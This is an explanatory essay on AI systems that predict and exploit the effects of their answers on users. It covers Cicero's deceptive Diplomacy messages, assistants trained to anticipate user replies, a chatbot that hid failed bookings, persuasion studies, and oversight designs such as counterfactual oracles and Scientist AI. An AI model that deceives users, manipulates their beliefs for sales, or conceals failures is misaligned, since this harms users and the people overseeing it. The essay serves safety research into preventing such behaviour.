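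Cicero predicts how a message would change a player's next move, and the prediction affects what it sends. However, the filter is designed to avoid blunders rather than to find the most persuasive message. When Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had kept with ones it had dropped and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. Its skill at planning moves seems to explain much more of this than its messages do. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. Copies that exchanged meaningful messages about moves finished with only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than copies that sent random messages from old games, and the true difference could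 easily be zero. By comparison, playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres.

They then ran 24 games that mixed Cicero with people, and Cicero won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before every round of negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the player then made a suggested move they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

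Predicting the effects of its messages therefore didn't make Cicero as persuasive as its opponents. Distrust may be part of the reason. The players knew an AI was in the game, and by the end they could usually identify it. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considers only how a message affects the current turn, not how it affects the relationship between the players over the rest of the game. A request that wins a territory now might lose Cicero an ally later, and Cicero wouldn't take that into account.

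### Did Cicero's predictions make it deceptive?

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful", and had it write messages based on the move it planned to make. But in *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues found several deceptive exchanges in records of its games. In one, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any such invasion, and told Germany once England was convinced. In another, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

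These two lies probably have different causes. The lie about the girlfriend is easy to explain without assuming the system predicted its effect. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because players often mention theirs in the training conversations.

The lie to England is more likely to involve prediction. The filter was partly meant to stop Cicero from revealing plans that an opponent could use against it. A draft that warned England about the invasion would presumably have scored badly, and a reassuring draft would have scored well. Cicero could end up deceiving England this way without representing the message as a lie. But the filter dropped messages in only a minority of cases, and the record of the conversation doesn't show whether Cicero ever drafted a more honest message.

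Examples like these also can't show how often Cicero was deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues used an automated detector to compare players' promises with their moves. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half the cases the detector flagged were real, and it could not detect false offers of alliance. Cicero may well have kept its word about specific moves more often than people did and still misled them in other ways.

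### Predicting the reply to a draft

Lewis and colleagues' bots and Cicero both compete with the people they talk to. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses effect prediction to make an assistant more helpful. In each round of a conversation, the assistant writes a short plan and decides whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. If it decides to write a draft, it follows these steps before the user sees anything:

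1. It writes the draft.
2. It writes the reply it expects from the user.
3. A fixed set of rules classifies the expected reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, based on question marks and phrases such as "wrong" or "could you".
4. If the expected reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. Otherwise it shows the draft to the user.

To train the predictions, the researchers need the user's reply to each draft, but the user replies only to the one the assistant shows. Another language model simulates the users, so after the conversation the researchers can go back and ask how the user would have replied to each discarded draft, which would be hard to do with a person. Training then makes the user's replies more probable as predictions, given the conversation and any earlier drafts and predictions, just as language models learn to predict text.

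At the same time, reward training compares four conversations about the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is the quality of the final result minus a small penalty for the user's time and effort. The score does not include prediction accuracy, and the researchers limit the prediction training so that its effect on the model's parameters is at most half that of the reward training.

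The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the larger Qwen3-32B simulated the user. The table shows scores out of 100 on three kinds of task.

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reward training alone | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Full method without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method without effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
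| Full method without either | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |

In maths, the full method scored 5.5 points higher than reward training alone. Training the predictions accounted for only 1.8 of those points, since the method scored 77.8 without it. The rest must come from other parts of the method, such as planning and revising. Without the effort penalty, prediction training added 5.0 points.

The 1.8-point difference is about as large as the standard error on each score, so it isn't convincing alone. But prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance. It also reduced the number of replies users had to write, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

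These comparisons may underestimate how much prediction helps, because the version without prediction training still wrote expected replies and revised its drafts in response to them. The experiment therefore measures only the benefit of training the predictions. A comparison with a version that revised its drafts without predicting anything would show how much prediction itself helps.

The researchers also measured how closely the predictions matched what users said. In coding, the overlap in words, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 14.0 to 43.8 with prediction training but fell to 12.8 with reward training alone. In maths and writing, reward training improved the predictions slightly, and prediction training improved them much more. This suggests that rewarding ordinary assistants for good conversations does little to teach them to write accurate predictions of the user. The model might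 still have become better at anticipating users without putting its predictions into words.

Nobody has shown that the method works with real users. The assistant learned to predict one simulated user, whose replies are probably more uniform than people's. It also almost stopped asking questions in maths and coding. This made sense in the experiment, where encouraging more questions lowered the scores, but it could be a problem with people whose needs are less predictable.

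The revision steps only make the assistant revise until it expects the user to be satisfied, which doesn't ensure that the answer is helpful. In the maths tasks, the simulated user had the correct answer, so satisfying it usually meant being right. The person asking about the sleep supplement has no correct answer to check against. If the assistant expected the plain answer to get the reply "That's disappointing, are you sure?" and the selling answer to get "Great, I'll order some", it might replace the first with the second. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to hide failed bookings because its users could not see the failures. An assistant that predicts users' reactions accurately could find a comforting answer like that on its first attempt.

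### Using reactions without predicting them

Some training methods use people's reactions to improve an assistant without requiring it to predict them. CollabLLM, a 2025 method that *Collaborative Theory of Mind* builds on, simulates during training how conversations would continue and rewards the assistant for replies that lead to better results later. The trained assistant may have learned to ask about a user's goals early simply because such questions led to good results.

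Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use only the user's next reaction. Their assistants handle customer-service tasks with simulated users, where the usual reward depends on whether the whole task succeeded. This tells the assistant nothing about which of its messages helped. Zhao and colleagues therefore label each reaction +1 if the user confirms something or supplies information the assistant asked for, −1 if the user objects or seems confused, and 0 if the reaction is vague. They compare each label with those from other attempts at the same stage and add the result to the usual reward:

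credit for a message = credit for the final result + λ × credit for the user's next reaction

The average success rate across nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Most of the improvement came from telecom support. In a single run, randomly assigning the positive and negative labels removed the benefit, so the content of the reactions mattered.

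Zhao and colleagues' assistant resembles the habitual answerer, because the method didn't require it to predict the effects of its answers. If an operator labelled purchases +1 and doubts −1, the same procedure would train the assistant to encourage purchases and avoid raising doubts. The gains can't be compared directly with those from *Collaborative Theory of Mind* because the tasks differ, so it remains unclear how much explicit prediction adds to a well-designed reward.

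### Persuading the average reader

To persuade someone, a system can choose its words by how people in general respond or by how this user will respond. The best evidence on the difference comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025). The researchers had chatbots discuss political issues with adults in the UK, and varied the model and the strategy it was told to use. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) reports that giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, ahead of psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Conversations with more information were more persuasive, whatever strategy the prompt specified.

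Tailoring messages to the individual had only a small effect. This fits the earlier evidence that a person's profile does little to help language models predict changes of mind. The small effect could mean that people respond to arguments in much the same way, so there is little to gain from choosing different arguments for different people. It could also mean that people respond differently, but the models can't tell who will respond to what.

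For example, suppose argument A moves half of all users by 12 points and the other half by 8, while argument B moves the first half by 8 and the second by 12. Sending everybody the same argument would move them by 10 points on average. A system that always predicted which argument would work better for each user would move them by 12. One that chose correctly 59% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did with pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, would achieve 0.59 × 12 + 0.41 × 8, or about 10.4. Researchers who tested this system would find that personalisation had a small effect of about 0.4 points, although perfect predictions would add 2. The 2025 result therefore applies to those chatbots and the information they had, and doesn't establish the most that any system could achieve.

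The importance of information also suggests that a model could persuade many people without predicting their reactions, by learning to pack its answers with facts. In MindGames, though, disclosing more facts was not clearly related to winning.

Stafford finds these results reassuring because they suggest that chatbots persuade people the way other people do, with evidence and argument. That is better than persuasion by psychological tricks, but evidence can also mislead, as it does in the selling answer about the supplement.

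The information may also be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, although the inaccuracy did not seem to make them more persuasive. Telling models to persuade people regardless of the truth didn't make them more persuasive either. The false claims look more like a by-product of producing so much information than a deliberate attempt to deceive.

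### Where the prediction happens

A system can use one model to both write answers and predict their effects, as in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, or it can split these tasks between components. In Cicero, the language model writes messages to fit a plan, and other components predict how each message would affect the recipient. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested chatbots that sent whichever reply a separate reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

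To test the claim that an answerer can't deliberately manipulate anyone if it doesn't predict its answers' effects, researchers need to examine more than the model that writes the answers. Suppose an operator has a language model write eight answers about the supplement, uses a second model to estimate how likely the user is to buy after reading each one, and sends the answer with the highest estimate. Researchers could probe the writing model thoroughly and find no forecast of the user's reaction, yet the system as a whole would be choosing answers by their predicted effects. The claim can hold only if "answerer" includes everything that helps select the answer.

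A separate scoring model is easy to find, and an operator who switches it off goes back to sending unselected answers. But if the operator trains the writing model on the answers the scoring model selected, the writing model would learn to produce answers that sell directly, and the operator could then delete the scoring model. Every answer would still reflect the scoring model's earlier predictions about users, though no part of the running system would be making predictions.

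## Can an answerer know its effects without choosing answers for them?

An answerer could predict how its answer will affect users without choosing the answer for that effect. A weather service, for example, may expect a storm warning to empty the supermarkets, but it issues the warning because a storm is coming.

Training shaped the habitual answerer's answers around their effects on users, although it predicts none of those effects. Several designs aim for the reverse, a system that can predict the effects of its answers but whose training never favours an answer because of them. These designs differ in how they keep people's reactions out of the score used in training.

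### Scoring only unread answers

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assumed the worst about it: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one answer available that would lead people to release it. Each question goes through four steps:

1. Someone asks for a forecast of a quantity F, such as a company's profit.
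2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the real value of F and scores the answer's accuracy.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². If the draw erases answers with probability e, this rule gives an average reward of

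−e × ((o − m)² + v)

where m and v are the mean and variance of F when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change m or v, so the oracle does best by answering m. A manipulative answer earns nothing when people read it and loses accuracy when they don't.

In the crowdfunding example, exaggeration reduced the forecast's error because backers read the forecast and made the result more predictable. Suppose that half of all campaigns succeed when there is no forecast. In the erased cases, a forecast of 1 then has an average error of 0.5, while a forecast of 0.5 has an average error of 0.25. Exaggeration now increases the error, even for an oracle that knows exactly how backers would respond.

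The oracle must be unable to influence the draw, tamper with the automatic scoring, or tell which answers the draw will erase. If it could tell, it could be accurate only in the answers that will be erased and say anything in the rest, because the rest aren't scored.

This kind of safety requires many questions and leaves some of them unanswered. If the draw erases 1% of answers, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples, and 1,000 people get no answer. The question must also have a result that a machine can check later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. For the supplement, an operator could ask how many hours a user will sleep after taking it for a month. After an erasure, the user would have to take it anyway and record the results.

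The forecasts can also be wrong in the cases that matter, when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a very small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but stayed high for published ones. An accurate published forecast for that company would have been 10.5, the fixed point, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

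The experiment confirms that this training produces forecasts that leave out their own influence. But the network's only input was a company's name, and it was trained only on erased cases, so it had no information about readers to ignore. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a system that knows its effects.

### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been lost, because the first may anticipate this. Suppose the second oracle forecasts a profit of 6, people read the forecast, and the company makes 7.8. The automatic system scores the first oracle against 7.8, so that oracle does best by predicting the profit after people read the second oracle's forecast, rather than the profit if nobody had read a forecast.

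If people keep asking until an answer gets through, no oracle is ever scored on a world without a forecast. If all the oracles are also copies that give the same answer, the only accurate forecast is 10.5, the self-confirming one that the design was meant to avoid.

Training copies together on their combined score can even restore the incentive to influence people. An answer that people read can make the company's profit more predictable and so improve the score of a copy whose answer was erased. Not asking again after an erasure could prevent this, but an assistant with millions of users will get the same question many times a day.

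### Leaving beliefs out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let people read the answers but leave part of their reaction out of the score. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, as a person's political beliefs may be. A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that don't run through the delicate part. In simplified form, the score of an action a is

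E[U, with a as the action but Z as it would be after a default action]

where U is the usual reward and Z is the delicate part.

For the supplement, Z is the user's belief about whether the product works, and U is the user's rating. Take the thumbs-up rates from the earlier example, but suppose that the plain answer is also clearer, which adds 5 percentage points whatever the user believes. With the plain answer as the default, the approval rates are:

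| | Ordinary score | Score with beliefs held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 63% | 63% |
| Selling answer | 82% | 58% |

The selling answer loses the advantage it gained by changing beliefs, while the plain answer keeps the credit for clarity.

Such a system can still respond to beliefs it did not set out to change. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a long route to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push someone off a narrow path into a river and take the short route for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent scored as though the person stayed on the path takes the long route. This second agent still takes the short route if the person has already ended up in the river.

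In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with penalties for changing people's preferences. A penalised system tries not to influence preferences, which may include stopping people from developing new interests, whereas a system with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them. A penalty on changed beliefs might lead the supplement answerer to keep the user away from a doctor who would change their mind, but a path-specific objective would give it no reason to.

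The AI's answers depend on which default developers choose. They could simulate what users would believe after an answer from a trusted system, use a rule for how beliefs usually change, or freeze the beliefs users started with. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) proposed using the AI's own behaviour as the default, with odd results. In one game, making paperclips causes people to press a shutdown button. The AI gets credit for making paperclips only if they don't press it, and for shutting down if they do. An AI that ignores its effect on the button does best by tossing a coin to choose between making paperclips and shutting down.

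Finding out what users would have believed is harder than choosing a default. Farquhar and colleagues note that when there is more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effect along one causal path, although a simulation can. Developers would also need to measure beliefs and decide which ones the system should not change.

### Influence as a side effect

A system can still influence users after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders, which chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The researchers calculated scores as though the recommendations had not changed users' preferences. Preferences then drifted less than with ordinary scores, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But they still drifted, and even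 random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition the researchers call stability.

*Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game company that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive sword. The player loses, concludes that the sword is the key to winning, and buys one. The company could score the matching algorithm as though the player's opinion of the sword had not changed. But the match also teaches the player about the game in general, and if that knowledge is correlated with the opinion, the algorithm may learn to act as though it were manipulating the opinion. The supplement answerer could do the same if its score ignored users' beliefs but still counted their hope. Testimonials raise both, so it would use testimonials to make users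 hopeful and would also give them the false belief.

A defender of the method replied in the comments that an incentive identifies what a system uses as a means, and that side effects are a separate problem. Another commenter gave an example where removing the incentive helps. A site suggests up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves after skipping one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. The first panda post gets a click with probability 0.4, but a user who reads it will click on every later panda post. Suggesting pandas brings an average of 2 clicks, compared with 0.97 for cats. A system that ignores the change in the user's tastes expects only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

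Kenton and colleagues are more doubtful about recommenders that optimise a model of the user's original opinions. Such a recommender may still adapt if people start to respond differently to its recommendations. By their definition of an agent, it would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the incentive diagram shows no incentive to do so.

A user's trust in the answerer is another path that a score focused on beliefs about supplements would miss. In a mathematical model, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, treats reliance r as the fraction of the time that a person does what the advice says. After each message it becomes

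(1 − δ)r + η(1 − r)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ten messages raise reliance from 20% to 57%. An oracle rewarded for approval in each round may give up some approval now to build reliance that pays off later. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy never does this in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Resetting the system's memory often enough removes the incentive, without making the system any worse at predicting people.

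### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that people can ask directly about the effects of its answers. The system, called Scientist AI, comes from the research organisation LawZero. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

The training data separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem goes in as a fact, while a supplement advert goes in as a record that a company said its product works. Whether the product works is a hidden variable, to which the Predictor assigns a probability. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating sales copy just because it was trained on a lot of advertising. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset by the rules of probability.

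Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor by the effects of releasing their answers, whether those effects are observed, predicted or desired. This would remove the pressure that produced the habitual answerer.

Bengio and colleagues define a formal version of the rule using swaps between futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior. Suppose two brands of supplement are interchangeable in this way, and training favours versions of the answerer that lead people to buy the first. Swapping the brands' futures would change which versions the training favours, so the training breaks the formal rule. Buying and not buying are unlikely to be interchangeable, so for that choice the protection comes mainly from the informal ban on using consequences. How the formal and informal rules relate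 is still an open question.

None of this prevents the Predictor from forecasting its own effects. Its training includes questions of the form "what would happen if the system released the answer q?", written

Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Here y is the event, x is the context, and "do" means that somebody sets the answer to q, so the answer is not treated as evidence about the past. The Predictor can answer because it learns from past data how causes work, and the same causes operate in the future. What happens after it answers does not affect that round of training, and can enter a later dataset only as an ordinary observation.

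A separate program, the Scaffold, controls which answers are released. It gets two probabilities of a specified harm from the Predictor, one if the answer is released and one if nothing is. It withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), reaches a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works and a 30% chance that releasing this figure causes harm. If the chance of harm is 5% when nothing is released, the difference in log-odds is 2.1, and the Scaffold could withhold the answer.

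The Scaffold can also handle forecasts that influence their own outcome. A 2025 proposal was to ask such questions supposing that the answer has no influence. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this wastes no answers, but there are no erased cases to check whether the system has applied the supposition correctly. It would also give 6 for the company whose profit depends on its forecast. Scientist AI can instead look for a forecast that remains correct after its release, which gives 10.5. If several forecasts would remain correct, as in the bank run example, the Scaffold can pick the one with the least predicted harm.

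So the complete system chooses its answers based on their predicted effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but they want the choice to follow explicit rules that people can audit, with no hidden preference in the Predictor. If "answerer" includes everything that selects the output, Scientist AI is an answerer that predicts effects and uses them for a limited purpose.

### What the safety theorem proves

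The paper's main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the Scaffold's checks:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

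The proof is short algebra because it assumes that a finite C exists. The main question is whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each. If 1% of Predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10 to the power of −20,000.

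They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is a poor assumption here, since a Predictor that underestimates the danger of emotional dependence would probably do so for every user. The argument for a small C is better, because without a signal from consequences, training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. Still, training might favour some other property that happens to correlate with danger. Red-teaming could find counterexamples to either claim but couldn't prove there are none.

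The theorem also does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. The paper does not report a trained system or give a complete algorithm for separating facts from claims. The evidence for Scientist AI is therefore theoretical, and the experiments on the other two designs used small simulations, not language models that talk to people.

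### Can a system start steering without a reward for it?

A capable system might work out that people read its answers and that some forecasts are self-fulfilling, even if training never rewarded it for using this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting a consequence is different from being selected to produce it. They are right about what training selects for, but training directly tests behaviour only in the situations it covers.

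One forecaster might report the probability that the evidence supports, while another reports whatever probability will turn out most accurate once people have read it. On records of past events, they give the same answers and get the same score, so the score neither favours the second forecaster nor rules it out. Their answers differ only in use, when the second exaggerates the crowdfunding campaign's chances.

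The counterfactual oracle addresses this because its erased cases include real future events. The second forecaster would lose accuracy in those cases, provided it couldn't tell that nobody would read its forecast. Scientist AI relies on an objective that reaches zero error only if every probability matches the posterior, including probabilities of future events, so an exaggerated forecast would count as an error. But the exact posterior is generally too hard to compute, so this protection depends on how well a practical objective approximates it.

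### Choosing which version to keep

Even when training doesn't favor answers for their effects on users, selecting among trained versions can, as it can with forecasters chosen for low error in use. Suppose developers train ten versions of an answerer on fixed data, release each to some users, and keep the one that sells the most supplements. If the versions' true sales rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the trial measures them accurately, the winner's rate will be about 3 points above average.

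Bengio and colleagues' rule covers this case, because it bans choosing between saved versions based on their effects after release. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar kind of selection in their simulation, replacing the worst recommenders with copies of the best every ten steps. They applied the path-specific score to this selection too, so having changed its users' tastes gave a recommender no advantage in it.

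A company would find such a rule hard to follow. If it withdraws a version because users came to harm, it is also selecting by consequences. Few people would want it to keep the harmful version, so the rule would need exceptions. Each exception would let some information about effects influence the choice of system, and the company would have to make sure that sales and approval did not influence it too.

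### Explanations and warnings

The most serious practical objection is that helpful answers often depend on predicting how the user will understand them. The person asking about the supplement may never have read a clinical trial. If the answer says the trials found "no significant difference", they might conclude that the supplement works a little. A good teacher would expect this and write that people who took the supplement slept no better than people who took a dummy pill. Warnings raise the same problem. "May interact with anticoagulants" is accurate, but someone who takes warfarin may not know that it is an anticoagulant.

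Suppose one draft would lead 40% of readers to wrongly conclude that they can safely combine the supplement with their medicine, and another would mislead only 10%. Sending the second draft for that reason means choosing an answer by its predicted effect on beliefs. A counterfactual oracle can't learn to do this from its score, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. A path-specific objective that leaves out all beliefs wouldn't reward it either, because it treats informing users and misleading them alike.

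An answerer could make its answers easier to understand by habitually using short sentences and everyday words with everyone. But that habit won't reveal what a particular user has misunderstood. To find out, it could ask the user, or it could predict the user's reply to a draft, as some assistants already do.

A better solution is to let the system choose answers for some effects but not others. Developers could score answers on how well they help a user understand the evidence, but not on whether they win approval or lead to purchases. In a system like Scientist AI, the Scaffold could use the Predictor to estimate how likely the user is to misunderstand each draft, then send the one least likely to be misunderstood. The proposed Scaffold uses such predictions mainly to decide whether to withhold an answer, so choosing among drafts would extend its role.

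Even correct understanding is risky as the only target. Suppose 10% of people who take the supplement feel groggy the next morning, and this user tends to halve any risk they read about. An answerer optimizing only for the accuracy of the user's final belief would lie and say 20%, so that the user ended up believing 10%. The Scaffold should therefore compare only drafts that report the evidence accurately and use its predictions to choose between ways of explaining it.

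Researchers could test this with a task from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Participants learn about two fictitious supplements, either by talking to a model or from flip cards. For example, one supplement brings on sleep quickly but may cause morning grogginess, while the other is slower and carries less risk. Participants then rate their preference from 0 to 100 and can give up part of a bonus payment for a trial supply. Researchers could add questions about what participants understood. They could then compare an assistant that picks the draft it predicts will be clearest with one that makes no predictions, and tell both that the operator earns a commission on one supplement. If the predicting assistant's users understood more than the other's and were no more likely to choose that supplement, its predictions would have helped users understand without being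 used to promote the product.
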